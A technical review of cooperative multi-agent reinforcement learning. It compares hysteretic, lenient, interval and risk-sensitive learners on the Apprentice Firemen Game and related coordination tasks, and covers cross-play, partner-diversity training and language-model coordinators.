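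The version with random rewards has two drop zones. One always gives a reward of 0.8. The other gives 1 on 60% of deliveries and 0.4 on the rest. That averages 0.76, so the agents should use the first zone. Palmer and Bloembergen trained 40 pairs of agents per method for 5,000 episodes each.

| Method | Runs that settled on the better zone |
|---|---|
| Hysteretic, b = 0.7 | 42.5% |
| Hysteretic, b higher near the end of the episode | 77.5% |
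| Lenient, ordinary exploration | 75% |
| Lenient, more exploration at high temperatures | 97.5% |
| The same with slower cooling | 100% |

The formula for hysteretic estimates helps explain the first result. With b at 0.7, the estimate for the random zone settles at 0.81, slightly above the certain zone's 0.8. The learner ranks the zones correctly only if b is above 0.75, but agents with b that high often failed to learn to carry the item at all, so no fixed value meets both requirements. The scheduled version avoids this problem by using a b of 0.9 for the last step and lower values for earlier steps. The lenient method does something similar through its temperatures.

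The increase from 97.5% to 100% is only one more successful run out of 40. According to a footnote in Palmer's thesis, the runs with slower cooling also had no slippery floor, which sent agents in a random direction on 10% of moves in the other lenient runs. The slower schedule needed about 1.7 million more steps per run. Still, the gap between the lenient and plain hysteretic learners is far too large to be chance.

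The 97.5% was also the best result from 27 combinations of settings. The lowest scores came from setting K to 1 with little exploration. Palmer and Bloembergen also report that, in early trials, the lenient agents consistently chose the wrong zone when trained with a popular technique that replays surprising experiences more often.

### Results in the Apprentice Firemen Game

Unlike the transportation task, the AFG draws agents towards safer choices. Palmer and colleagues tested the three hysteretic versions, one lenient version and the interval method with all three reward tables. For each combination, they trained 30 pairs in layout 1, 30 in layout 2 and another 30 in layout 2 with ten civilians. Training lasted 5,000 episodes, or 10,000 for lenient learners and for all runs with civilians. The published results are mostly plots that show which way the agents' choices moved but don't give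 success rates.

With deterministic rewards, three kinds of forgiving learner overcame relative overgeneralisation: hysteretic learners with b at 0.5, lenient learners and interval learners. Hysteretic learners with b at 0.9, which give worse-than-expected rewards almost full weight, drifted towards two blankets.

When civilians blocked the way, those same learners went one stage further, to two extinguishers. Hysteretic learners with b at 0.5 and 0.7 also reached better outcomes with civilians than without. Palmer and colleagues found this surprising and called for further investigation. Longer training may explain it, because the hysteretic learners had twice as many episodes in the runs with civilians. Runs of 10,000 episodes without civilians would show whether the civilians themselves helped.

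Forgiving low rewards became a drawback when rewards were partially stochastic. Hysteretic learners with b = 0.5 took extinguishers more often than they did with deterministic rewards. Lenient learners still moved towards two explosives in both layouts, but had limited success when civilians were present. The interval learners favoured two extinguishers at first and later chose explosives in most episodes.

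With fully stochastic rewards, the second agent in hysteretic pairs with b = 0.5 took more blankets. Lenient learners coped in layout 1 but struggled in layout 2, where neither agent can see what the other picks up. The interval learners again mostly chose explosives, though they took slightly more blankets than before. A couple of their runs in layout 2 did worse, but pairs still often chose two explosives there.

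The interval method was therefore the only one that did well across all the settings. Its advantage was largest when the agents could not see each other as they chose and rewards or delays were random. The percentage size of this advantage cannot be determined from the plots.

### Why did lenient learners struggle with civilians?

With civilians in the way, the extinguisher's Q-value often overtakes the explosive's. This causes problems when it happens to only one of the two agents, because that agent switches to extinguishers while its partner still brings explosives, and their choices are mismatched for a long period. An interval learner discards those episodes, so the explosive keeps its high value and the agents can return to it. A lenient learner whose temperature has already cooled counts every penalty in full.

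Slower cooling would protect it for longer but also delay the end of exploration. Palmer and colleagues chose a slow schedule and found that the lenient agents had still not settled after 10,000 episodes.

The lenient agents' lower share of explosives partly reflects unfinished exploration, which resulted from their settings. The maximum temperature for a revisited combination starts at 1 and shrinks by 0.02% per episode, so it is still 0.135 after 10,000 episodes. At that temperature, an agent ignores 13% of bad results. It also moves at random 61% of the time, since the probability of a random move is T^0.25, where T is the temperature. Other learners had an exploration rate that fell to 5%. Situations that the lenient agents meet often can cool faster than the maximum does, but many will not in a game with millions of combinations.

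The 2019 paper suggests that more training time would raise that share, and Palmer's thesis suggests that further tuning would too. The lenient learners also used K = 1, whereas the best results in the transportation task came with K = 3. The AFG results show that this lenient learner did not master the game with these settings and this much training, but they are weaker evidence about leniency in general.

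### What the interval method needs to know

Unlike the other methods, NUI-DDQN uses a record of which item the agent carried, which the program checks after every episode to file the episode under that item. In a task without such a clear marker, a classifier would have to sort the episodes, and its errors would put some of them into the wrong interval.

Keeping a separate memory for each item may also help on its own, because a rarely used explosive stays in the training data. A single memory gradually fills with episodes that involve whichever item the agents currently favour, and a neural network can then forget what it learned about the others. A run with separate memories but without the interval test would show how much of the improvement comes from discarding mismatches.

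The test relies on the assumption that the lowest reward for good coordination is higher than the penalty for a mismatch. Palmer calls the idea behind the method "a strong assumption", but lists several games in which it holds. It clearly holds for the explosive in the deterministic AFG, where a matched pair earns 0.8 and a mismatched pair earns −1.

In the fully stochastic AFG, a mismatch sometimes gives 0.2 and two extinguishers sometimes give 0, so no cut-off on the extinguisher's rewards can keep the 0 and reject the 0.2. The explosive is easier to protect because a matched pair never earns less than 0.7. But the cut-off loosens as mismatches become more common, since they lower the recent mean and raise the standard deviation. If 10% of the explosive's recent episodes are mismatches and the rest are matches, the mean minus the standard deviation is about 0.26, assuming even odds for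 the random rewards, which still excludes the 0.2. At 20%, the figure is close to 0, and only the bottom of the interval, which falls over time, can still exclude the 0.2.

Overlap does not always prevent agents from finding the best joint action. Palmer also tried a version of the interval method on the one-shot games, including the fully stochastic Climb Game, where a mismatch gives 5 half the time and two extinguishers can give 0. With either of two settings that widened the interval slowly and ended exploration early, agents found the best joint action in all 1,000 runs in every game he tested, with two or four agents and with larger penalties. Faster widening or longer exploration lowered the success rate in some games.

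Palmer then made trained agents occasionally take an unintended action. The interval method still worked with small amounts of this noise in most games, but a lenient method in which both agents update at the same moments usually did better. That method needs a form of coordination during training that fully separate learners lack, and he expected it to be hard to extend to a gridworld.

Another difficulty arises when a good joint action has random rewards. In the partially stochastic AFG, the lower bound of the extinguisher's interval starts at its best reward, 1.0. The agent needs about 139 episodes with a reward of 1.0 before this bound reaches 0 and it can store the low-reward half of the outcomes. Until then it trains almost only on high-reward outcomes, which could explain why Palmer and colleagues' agents favored extinguishers early on.

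Under the published formula, this could go on indefinitely. If both agents always took extinguishers, their recent rewards would have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.49. The cut-off would be 0.11, so they would discard every 0. The cut-off falls below 0 only when the mismatch rate reaches about 3%. The agents did move on to explosives in the experiments, possibly because leftover exploration caused enough mismatches.

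The assumption fails most seriously when the joint action that looks best is itself dangerous. Suppose two explosives earned 0.8 in 80% of episodes but injured someone in the other 20%, for a reward of −1. Their average reward would be 0.44, so agents should prefer two extinguishers at 0.6. The interval method would treat every injury as a mismatch and delete it from memory, leaving the explosive's estimate at 0.8. An ordinary learner with a well-behaved partner would get this right. Results from the AFG cannot reveal this problem because two explosives never earn less than 0.7 there.

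### Hunting games with a penalty for acting alone

Palmer's 2020 thesis repeats the AFG results, and the 2021 Fireman task reuses the game mainly to compare software. Later work tests the same difficulty in other settings, including grid games in which agents hunt prey.

*Deep Maximum Q-Learning* (Dam, 2022), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes two hunters next to their prey. Each can choose "catch", stand still or move in one of four directions. If both choose "catch", the team earns r, but if only one does, the team incurs a penalty p. If a hunter's partner picks among the six actions at random, catching earns (r − 5p)/6 on average and any other action earns −p/6, so catching looks worse when p exceeds r/4. This happens even without a deceptive second-best outcome in the reward table, because doing nothing is safe enough.

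In Dam's method, DMQL, each agent records high estimates of each action's value in each group of similar situations. When a new learning target is lower than the recorded value, the agent trains on the recorded value instead. In the earlier example, the −1 would become close to 0.8. A lenient learner discards a bad result, but DMQL replaces it and can still learn from the step. Dam expects this to be more efficient. Recorded values shrink a little after each use, so that one overestimate does not stay in the record forever.

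Dam reports that the method prevented relative overgeneralisation in small grids even when it treated every situation separately. In larger grids it had to group similar situations, which caused new problems. Grouping by what surrounds the agent makes sense because moving a whole scene two cells to the left usually leaves the best action unchanged. But two scenes can look the same from nearby and call for different actions, and the agent may then use a high value learned in one scene when it is in the other. Restricting the method to selected situations, such as those with prey within reach, helped. It also worked when hunters saw only part of the grid.

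Maximum-based methods suit this game because a joint catch always gives the same reward. If the rewards were random, these methods would make the same error that leads them to choose (B, B) in the partially stochastic Climb Game. DMQL can switch to averaging during training, but the designer must decide when, just as they must decide when a lenient learner should stop being lenient.

More recent results show that training agents together does not remove the difficulty. In *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a larger hunt with eight predators and eight prey. Predators earn 10 when at least two of them capture the same prey at once. The researchers set the penalty for a lone capture at 0, 2 or 5.

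Most of the methods compared were based on value factorisation. During training, a central program learns a value for the whole team and splits it into one value per agent, so that each agent can later choose by itself. All the methods did well without a penalty. As the penalty grew, most existing ones stopped trying to capture anything and ended with a return near 0. WQMIX, also an existing method, still did well under moderate penalties but not under larger ones. By Dam's calculation, attempting a capture with a random partner nearby becomes unattractive when the penalty exceeds 2.5, which lies between the two penalties tested. Many predators will have no partner nearby, though, so even the smaller penalty can discourage them from trying.

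A return of 0 in this task probably means that the predators have stopped attempting captures, whereas in the AFG it means that an explosive and a blanket have put out a fire together. Counting capture attempts as well as successes would distinguish a team that has stopped trying from one whose penalties cancel out the reward from its captures.

Tao and colleagues explain the failures through stable points, joint actions that training does not leave once it has reached them. A poor joint action can be stable, and the best one can be unstable. Their remedy is to choose in several rounds. They illustrate it with this table:

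| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **B** | −12 | 3 | 0 |
| **C** | −12 | 0 | 5 |

A standard factorisation method picks (C, C), which gives 5. Before the next round, the program subtracts 5 from every cell and sets all negative results to 0. This removes the penalties around (A, A) and leaves it as the only positive cell, with a value of 3, so the method finds it easily in the second round. If the method chose (B, B) in the first round of the Climb Game, the same operation would leave (A, A) with 4 and every other cell with 0.

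With this method, the predators earned the best returns at every penalty level. The share of decisions that came from the second round rose from 30% without a penalty to nearly 50% with the largest one. When Tao and colleagues kept the rounds but removed the subtraction, the predators hunted less well, so the extra rounds alone do not explain the gain.

The method still has to come across the best joint action during training. In randomly generated one-step games with three agents and five actions each, 5 of the 125 joint actions gave a positive reward, and the method always found the best one. With five agents and eight actions each, only 8 of the 32,768 joint actions gave a positive reward, and the method often failed, though it still did better than the other methods.

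Independent learners could not use this method as it stands, because it needs an estimate of the reward for each combination of the agents' actions, and agents must know what everyone chose in the previous round. Tao and colleagues describe it as a possible form of communication. It removes the penalties from the table by giving agents information that the AFG is designed to hide from them.

### Agents that exchange messages before acting

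*Action-Graph Policies* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026) also lets agents share information when they act. The method represents each agent's possible actions as points in a single network. The points exchange learned messages, and each agent receives a summary of how its options fit with those of the others. All agents then act at the same time, without seeing what the others have chosen.

In the main test, six agents each receive a private number between 0 and 1, and the two with the highest numbers should act. The team earns 1 if exactly those two act and −1 otherwise. Agents using the new method succeeded 95.7% of the time, compared with between 23% and 45% for seven other methods, including independent Q-learning. In a harder version, the team also pays a penalty of 0.5 when two agents with similar numbers both act. The new method still succeeded about 96% of the time, while the others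 did substantially worse than before. When the connections between different agents' actions were removed, the new method performed about as well as the others.

Gupta and colleagues compare these results with a theoretical limit of 33% for agents that decide separately. This limit assumes that each of the six agents acts with probability 1/3, so that exactly two act in 33% of cases. If any two agents could act, separate agents could do the task perfectly, with the same two always acting and the other four never acting. The private numbers prevent this by changing which agents should act each time. Deep coordination graphs, one of the methods that scored lower, also passes messages at the time of action and reached 45%, so messages help only if they carry the right information.

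These are one-step games, and the paper's longer tasks take place in continuous space instead of on a grid. In the selection task, an agent must learn something about the others' numbers to know whether to act. In the Climb Game, by contrast, the best joint action is always (A, A), so two agents that have learned to play A need no messages to keep doing so. Gupta and colleagues show how to coordinate when separate agents lack information at the moment of choice, but a method for the AFG has to stop agents from abandoning a good choice during training, when most of their early experience counts against it.

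## Do agents learn to adapt to what their partner chose?

In the AFG's first layout, one agent can see which equipment the other picks up before choosing its own, while in the second, neither agent can see its partner's choice. Palmer and colleagues expected independent learners to avoid mismatches in the first layout by learning the best response to what they see.

With deterministic rewards, the follower's best replies are:

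| Leader's item | Best reply if the second agent follows | Best reply if the first agent follows |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive | Explosive (0.8) | Explosive (0.8) |
| Extinguisher | Extinguisher (0.6) | Extinguisher (0.6) |
| Blanket | Blanket (0.4) | Extinguisher (0.5) |

The follower should copy the leader's choice, except that the first agent should take an extinguisher when the leader takes a blanket. A leader that expects these responses should take the explosive.

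The leader's best choice can change if the follower is unreliable. Suppose the follower gives the best reply with probability r and otherwise takes one of the other two items at random. The first agent should then lead with the explosive rather than the blanket only if r is above 56%, and the second agent only if r is above 70%. An untrained follower gives the best reply about a third of the time, so early in training the leader has the same incentive to choose the blanket as in the one-shot game.

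The follower has an easier problem than the leader. Once its partner has turned red, the follower's reward depends only on its own item (0.8 for an explosive, −1 for an extinguisher and 0 for a blanket), so relative overgeneralisation cannot distort its choice. But the follower needs practice with red partners, and it gets little if the leader stops choosing explosives early in training.

### Visible and hidden choices compared

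In most settings, pairs had a higher average coordinated reward (the mean reward excluding mismatches) when the partner's choice was visible. The difference was clearest for hysteretic learners with b at 0.7 or 0.9, which discount bad results only slightly. In layout 1, where the choice was visible, many of their runs reached about 0.8 with every reward table. In layout 2, where it was hidden, only two of 180 runs did, both with b at 0.7 and random rewards.

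There were three exceptions. Lenient learners reached 0.8 in more runs when the choice was hidden, with both deterministic and partially stochastic rewards. Hysteretic learners with b at 0.5 did too when rewards were partially stochastic. The interval learners did about equally well in both layouts, apart from a couple of runs that did worse in layout 2 with fully stochastic rewards.

Palmer and colleagues do not explain the exceptions. All three involve very forgiving learners, which may benefit less from seeing their partner. For lenient learners, a visible partner could even be a disadvantage, because an agent in layout 1 sees both its partner and the fire while it chooses, which multiplies the situations whose temperatures have to cool. That explanation would not cover the hysteretic exception.

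The comparison also cannot show that visibility caused the difference, because the layouts differ in more than visibility. Layout 2 has a larger grid and a narrower view, while agents in layout 1 share one pickup area, where they can get in each other's way.

Walking distances may also differ, which matters because rewards are discounted. At the moment of choice, the gap between rewards of 0.8 and 0.6 is worth 0.12 if the episode ends 10 steps after the pickup, but only 0.04 if it ends 30 steps after. In the longer case, the neural network has to detect a much smaller difference.

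### Can a follower cope with a different leader?

Palmer and colleagues also tested adaptation more directly in a small follow-up trial. In 20 sets of fixed policies from a simplified version of layout 1, they found signs that one agent in a pair waits to see what the other picks up. They then sorted the policies into a group that mostly used explosives and a group that mostly used extinguishers, and paired leaders with followers across the groups.

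When the new leader took explosives, half of the followers from the extinguisher group did too. The reverse pairing gave the same result. The remaining followers apparently had not learned to respond to an unfamiliar choice, even though they could see it.

A follower that waits and watches its leader may still have only memorised that leader's habit. In a pair that has settled on explosives, a follower that copies its leader and one that always takes explosives behave identically and earn the same reward. The follower has a reason to learn the difference only if the leader sometimes takes something else, which rarely happens late in training.

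The trial is very preliminary. Palmer and colleagues describe it in a few sentences under future work, without giving the learning method, the reward table, the size of each group or the number of test episodes. Even if all 20 sets contributed a follower, an observed share of one half would be compatible with a true share from 27% to 73%. Palmer repeats the finding in his 2020 thesis and says the cause is still under investigation.

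### How cross-play works

The trial is a partial form of cross-play, which tests agents with partners they did not train with. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the usual definition for two agents. If J is the mean return of a pair, the cross-play score of runs i and j is

½ × [J(agent 1 from i, agent 2 from j) + J(agent 1 from j, agent 2 from i)].

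Researchers pair agents from different training runs, average the score over all such pairs, and compare it with self-play, the score of agents with their own training partners. A large gap means the agents depend on habits they share only with those partners.

An invented example shows how this would work in the deterministic AFG. Suppose ten pairs have settled on explosives and ten on extinguishers, and the first agent always leads. Their average self-play score is 0.7. The cross-play score depends on how many followers copy a leader from the other group, if the rest stick to their usual item:

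| Followers that adapt | Cross-play | Gap to self-play |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.19 | 0.89 |
| Half | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| All | 0.70 | 0 |

The gap disappears in the last row even though half the leaders still choose the second-best item. The gap would also be zero if all 20 pairs always took explosives and no follower had learned to adapt. A better test of adaptation is to script the leader to take each of the three items in turn and record how the follower responds.

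Standard cross-play would be a harder test for AFG agents than the 2019 trial was. The first agent might lead in some runs and the second in others, so cross-play would also pair two leaders or two followers. Two followers could each wait for the other until the step limit. Palmer and colleagues avoided this by always pairing a leader with a follower.

Most studies of cross-play use runs of one program that differ only in their random seed. Wolski and colleagues tested whether such runs are a fair substitute for agents built by different teams. They trained agents for Yokai, a cooperative card game, with Other-Play, a method that discourages agents from relying on arbitrary choices between equivalent options. They varied details such as the network and the discount factor, and dropped 11 of 22 versions because the agents played poorly even with their own partners. For the remaining versions,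 cross-play scores averaged 4.89 between agents of the same version and 4.85 between agents of different versions. This supports the substitution, though only for one method in one game.

### Practice with partners that avoid certain states

If followers fail because they have met only one kind of leader, training should expose them to several. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this by adding artificial penalties. "Zero-shot" here means the agents have not practiced together.

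Their method trains two policies side by side. The first sees which states of the game are currently "blocked" and loses reward as it gets close to them:

training reward = task reward − α × Σ 1/(distance to blocked state + ε),

where α sets the size of the penalty and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Because the penalty rules out the usual route, this policy learns other ways to do the task. The second policy, which is the one used afterwards, never sees the blocked states and earns the ordinary reward. It practises with copies of itself and with partners that are avoiding various states.

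Blocking an essential state, such as the one where an agent picks up a plate, would produce a useless partner. The program therefore estimates how much each block reduces value and gradually selects the more harmful ones less often.

Kang and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked, a kitchen gridworld where two agents prepare and deliver dishes, and in Multi-Destination Spread, where four agents on a 5 by 5 grid must reach four different goals. There are 24 ways to assign the four goals to the four agents, and independently trained agents often settle on incompatible assignments.

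| Task | Ordinary training: self-play | Ordinary training: cross-play | State blocking: self-play | State blocking: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Destination Spread | 990 | 77 | 982 | 957 |
| Overcooked, Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 | 246 | 168 |
| Overcooked, Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 | 333 | 316 |
| Overcooked, Cramped Room | 253 | 187 | 257 | 256 |
| Overcooked, Forced Coordination | 200 | 10 | 193 | 160 |

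In Counter Circuit, the cross-play score fell from 168 to 38 when Kang and colleagues left out the partners with blocked states, and to 69 when they left out the copies. Picking blocked states at random instead of by cost gave 119. In a test with 40 people, the method also scored higher than the competing methods on all five kitchen layouts. Some of this advantage may come from tuning, because they tuned their method separately for each environment but ran the others from their official implementations.

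In the AFG, blocking the explosive's cell would create partners that fetch extinguishers, giving a follower in layout 1 the practice it lacks. In layout 2, the same training could backfire by teaching both agents to take blankets. If half of an agent's partners bring explosives and half bring extinguishers, and it cannot see which, an explosive earns −0.1 on average, an extinguisher −0.2, and a blanket 0 for the first agent and 0.25 for the second. Varied partners help an agent adapt only if it can find out what its partner chose before making its own choice.

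### Learning to wait and learning to lead

A follower that can see its partner's choice may still not use it. In *ColorGrid* (2025), a grid where the colour of the blocks worth collecting changes at random, a follower trained with a fixed leader only occasionally learned to infer the right colour from the leader's behaviour. The follower did best when collecting blocks at random carried no penalty on average, but it still collected some of the wrong colour.

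*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) had more success by training followers and leaders in stages. In its version of Overcooked, two agents must settle on one of three recipes without communicating. The first stage trains agents with fixed partners that have different recipes. An agent that memorised one recipe would fail with most of these partners, so it has to watch what its partner does. These agents committed to a recipe after their partner in 85.5% of episodes.

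The second stage trains a new agent with those followers, which no longer change. Because the followers wait, the new agent learns to go first. It went first in 79.6% of episodes, and the follower adopted its recipe in 84% of those.

The agent succeeded in 82% of episodes with followers it had not trained with. Agents that had simply learned together succeeded in every episode with their training partners, but in 18.75% of episodes with new ones. Some of the new pairs failed even though both agents preferred the same recipe, so the agents must also have depended on other habits.

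In a variant where each partner could make only some of the recipes, the leader learned to pick up one ingredient and watch its partner's reaction. When the partner could not make that recipe, the leader switched in 61% of episodes, but only 21% of the episodes with a switch succeeded. An agent in the AFG cannot test its partner this way because its first pickup is final.

### Signals, commitments and second thoughts

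Whether agents can take back a choice also matters in theory. Kuhle (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, studies the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or settle for a smaller but safer catch. Before acting, each hunter prepares, gets an imperfect look at the other's gear, and can call off the hunt and start again, though this causes a delay.

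If the hunters occasionally prepare for the stag by mistake, then the better outcome becomes nearly certain as the signals become accurate and the delays cheap. A hunter can keep preparing for the stag and go ahead only when the other hunter seems to have done the same. With perfect signals, the value of this strategy as a share of the best payoff is

e / (1 − δ(1 − e)),

where e is the chance of a mistake and δ is the discount per restart. If e is 5%, waiting is worth 51% of the best payoff when a restart costs 5%, and 84% when it costs 1%. Two extinguishers earn 75% of what two explosives do, so with comparable payoffs only the cheaper restart would make it worth holding out.

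Kuhle's result also requires that each player can veto the hunt. In the AFG, an agent that sees a mismatch has a veto of sorts because it can stay away from the fire, but it cannot go back and change its equipment. The AFG's payoffs differ from Kuhle's, which are all positive. Layout 1 is closer to the earlier models that Kuhle reviews, where one player commits to the cooperative action and the other can safely follow.

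Agents could also announce their choice. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), self-interested agents learn to make commitments before they act and do better than independent learners. In a team game, a binding announcement would still remove uncertainty about what a partner will bring, even though partners have no reason to betray each other.

A signal without an agreed meaning can be worse than none. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a game where one player sees a cat or a dog and the other has to guess which. A right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10. The first player can pay 5 to reveal the animal, which guarantees a total of 5, or switch a light on or off for free. Nothing in the rules links the light to either animal, so partners who interpret it independently will average about 0.

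Pairs of different models often used the light anyway and scored well below 5. When told that its partner was a copy of itself, GPT-5.2 revealed the animal in about 5% of cases, down from 75%. A shared instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions led the models to choose the safe option consistently, but in other tasks it stopped them from forming useful conventions as they played. The AFG is easier in this respect because only one pair of items earns 0.8 and the agents can identify it without a convention.

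Agents can also look for shared reference points in their surroundings. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) encourage agents to visually attend to the same prominent objects, and report that this improves coordination with unknown partners.

### Programs that adapt during play

Newer language models do much better when they can write a policy as a program, run it and revise it. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave each model two hours per program and let it test the program only with a copy of itself. They then paired programs from separate runs in Overcooked V2, a version of the kitchen game designed to test coordination with new partners.

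On one layout where partners must form a convention during play, agents from ordinary self-play training earned 194 with their own partner and −30 with a new one. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 earned 231 and 218, respectively. The researchers found programs that signal which convention they will use, detect when the partner departs from it, and switch to another. Some also take on complementary roles, as two AFG agents must if one is to wait for the other.

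Programs written by different models also worked well together. The models may share ideas from their original training about how to play such games, which would make their programs more compatible. Memorised solutions are unlikely to fully explain the results, since GPT-6 Astra beat all the earlier methods on the six standard layouts even though it could not name any of them. The programs also stayed compatible on two new layouts that the researchers designed. Less capable models scored lower, both with their own partners and with new ones.

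## Does optimism or caution lead to better coordination?

When an agent incurs a penalty because of its partner's choice, it can assume that the partner will improve or prepare for the partner to do worse. The hysteretic, lenient and interval learners in the AFG experiments take the first approach, since they discount or discard many bad results. Other researchers take the second by training each agent with an imagined partner that behaves worse than the real one, and they report that this increases cooperation. Both approaches can use the same formula with opposite signs, so researchers can calculate the effect of each in a given game.

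### One formula for both attitudes

Suppose an agent's reward R for an action depends on what its partner does. An ordinary learner values the action at the average of R. An optimistic, or risk-seeking, learner values it at

(1/β) × ln(average of e^(βR)),

where β is a positive number that sets the strength of the optimism. The exponential gives high rewards extra weight. A cautious, or risk-averse, learner uses

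−(1/β) × ln(average of e^(−βR)),

which gives low rewards extra weight. As β approaches zero, both formulas approach the ordinary average.

The optimistic value also equals what the agent would expect to receive if its partner shifted its behaviour in the agent's favour, minus a penalty for the size of the shift. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence divided by β, where the KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The cautious value assumes a shift against the agent, and the same penalty limits how hostile the imagined partner can be.

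The table applies these formulas to the first agent in the deterministic AFG, with β = 3 and a partner who picks at random. The last column assumes a partner who brings either an explosive or an extinguisher, and shows how often the partner must bring an explosive before the agent should bring one too.

| Attitude | Explosive | Extinguisher | Blanket | Explosives needed from partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
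| Optimistic | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 35% |
| Ordinary | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 56% |
| Cautious | −0.65 | −0.64 | 0.09 | 95% |

When evaluating the explosive, an optimistic agent assumes a 91% chance that its partner will also bring an explosive, while a cautious agent assumes a 95% chance that its partner will bring an extinguisher. The cautious agent therefore prefers the blanket even more strongly than an ordinary learner does. Caution would be a poor way to train cooperative agents if it always had this effect.

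### Optimism on small grids

*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* provides the formal basis for the optimistic half of the table. It defines an optimistic value for a whole policy and derives a learning rule that gives exponentially more weight to actions that do better than expected.

The paper tests the rule on a grid in which two agents each move around a loop of four positions. They do best when both are at position 2, but if one strays to position 1 or 3, they incur a penalty of 10. Staying together at position 4 gives a lower reward but is less sensitive to a partner's errors. Ordinary learners ended up mostly at position 4, and optimistic learners mostly at position 2. The algorithm computed all values exactly, so the experiment shows that the objective favours the better outcome but doesn't test whether agents would find it from their own noisy experience.

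In a second test, which did use sampled experience, two agents had to keep a ball centred on a table they tilted together. Over 10 runs, the best optimistic setting earned 169.2, hysteretic learning 167.9 and ordinary learning 167.1. Given the spread between runs, the optimistic setting's lead over either method is not statistically significant at the 5% level, so the evidence for optimism comes mainly from the grid.

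The theory has two limits that matter for tasks like the AFG. First, optimism has no effect once both agents always choose the same action, because any shift away from a certainty carries an infinite penalty. The paper proves that for such fixed policies, the resting points of optimistic learning are exactly the Nash equilibria. Two agents that always choose extinguishers would therefore keep choosing them. Second, an independent learner needs to be optimistic about the agents' choices but average over chance. The formal definition does this, but the version for separate agents does not when rewards are random, because it averages the exponentials of the rewards received. With β = 3, it would value two extinguishers in the partially stochastic AFG at 0.84, above the 0.8 for two explosives.

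In *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026) use optimism only as a starting aid. Their method improves one agent at a time while the others stay fixed. It begins with a risk-seeking objective and gradually lowers β to zero, so the agents end up maximising the ordinary average return.

They illustrate the benefit with a team game in which (A, A) gives 2, (B, B) gives 6 and any mismatch gives −10. Suppose each agent starts out playing A 90% of the time. A then earns 0.8 on average and B earns −8.4, so agents that maximize average reward settle on A. With β above about 0.55, the rare reward of 6 outweighs the frequent penalties, so the first agent to update switches to B and the other follows.

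The method also changes policies gradually by mixing each new policy with the old one. Without this step, every agent would play a single action with certainty after its first update, and some situations would never come up again. Sinha and colleagues tested both parts of the method on two cooperative gridworld tasks. In Cooperative Box Pushing, each agent can push a small box alone for a small reward, or both can push a large box together for a large reward. In Mars Rovers, two agents on a 2 by 2 grid examine four sites, two of which need both agents to drill together. Drilling at a site that only needed a sample brings a large penalty.

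| Version of the method | Box Pushing, 100 steps | Mars Rovers, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism and gradual changes | 2,352 | 253 |
| Optimism only | 598 | 249 |
| Gradual changes only | 771 | 179 |
| Neither | 753 | 178 |

Optimism accounts for nearly all of the gain in Mars Rovers. In Box Pushing, optimism alone lowered the score, which rose only when the agents also changed their policies gradually. These scores make the full method look somewhat better than it is, because the reduced versions used its settings and its own scores are the best from five random starts. Unlike independent learners, the program was also given the rules of each environment in advance.

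### The stag hunt

The stag hunt has the same tension between a safe outcome and a better one as the team games above, but each agent gets its own reward. Catching a stag requires both hunters, while either can catch a hare alone. Suppose the stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3 to whoever catches it, and a hunter who hunts the stag alone gets 0.

Both hunting the stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hares. The first is *payoff-dominant*, which means that it pays everyone more. The second is *risk-dominant*, which in a symmetric game like this means that its action is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to do either. If c is the payoff for a shared stag, h for a hare and s for waiting alone, a hunter should go for the stag only if its partner does so with a probability above

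p* = (h − s)/(c − s).

With these payoffs p* is 75%. The hare is risk-dominant whenever p* is above 50%.

This conflict depends on the hunters being rewarded separately. If they pooled their catch, each would receive 3 for a mismatch, 6 for two hares and 8 for the stag, and the threshold p* would fall to 37.5%. Pooling halves p* whatever the payoffs are, so the stag becomes both the best and the less risky choice. This agrees with Wei and Luke's proof that two-action team games cannot produce relative overgeneralisation.

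Pooling rewards was also an early remedy. *Prosocial Learning Agents Solve Generalized Stag Hunts Better than Selfish Ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) showed that making even one agent value its partner's reward can raise the chance that a group reaches the better equilibrium. This requires the agent to know what its partner earns.

Optimism can help agents coordinate even when their rewards are separate. *Learning Generalizable Risk-Sensitive Policies to Coordinate in Decentralized Multi-Agent General-Sum Games* (Liu, Guo and Fang, 2022) gave self-interested agents a bonus for risk-seeking and tested them on two grid versions of the stag hunt. In Monster-Hunt, agents can collect apples alone or catch a monster together, but an agent that meets the monster alone loses points. In Escalation, both agents earn points by stepping onto a lit cell together, and then a neighbouring cell lights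 up. If one agent leaves, the other loses points, and the loss is larger the longer they have cooperated. The risk-seeking agents learned to cooperate in both games.

### A grid where caution produces cooperation

Zhang and Mazumdar (2026), in *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion*, report the opposite result on a 5 by 5 grid. Two agents start in the upper-left corner. The lower-right corner is a cooperation zone for both, and each of the other two corners is a defection zone for one of the agents. At every step, an agent's reward depends on where both of them are:

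| Where the agent is | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation zone | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Own defection zone | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that enters its defection zone has to stay there until the episode ends after 50 steps. In the cooperation zone, the environment has a 70% chance of holding an agent in place at each step.

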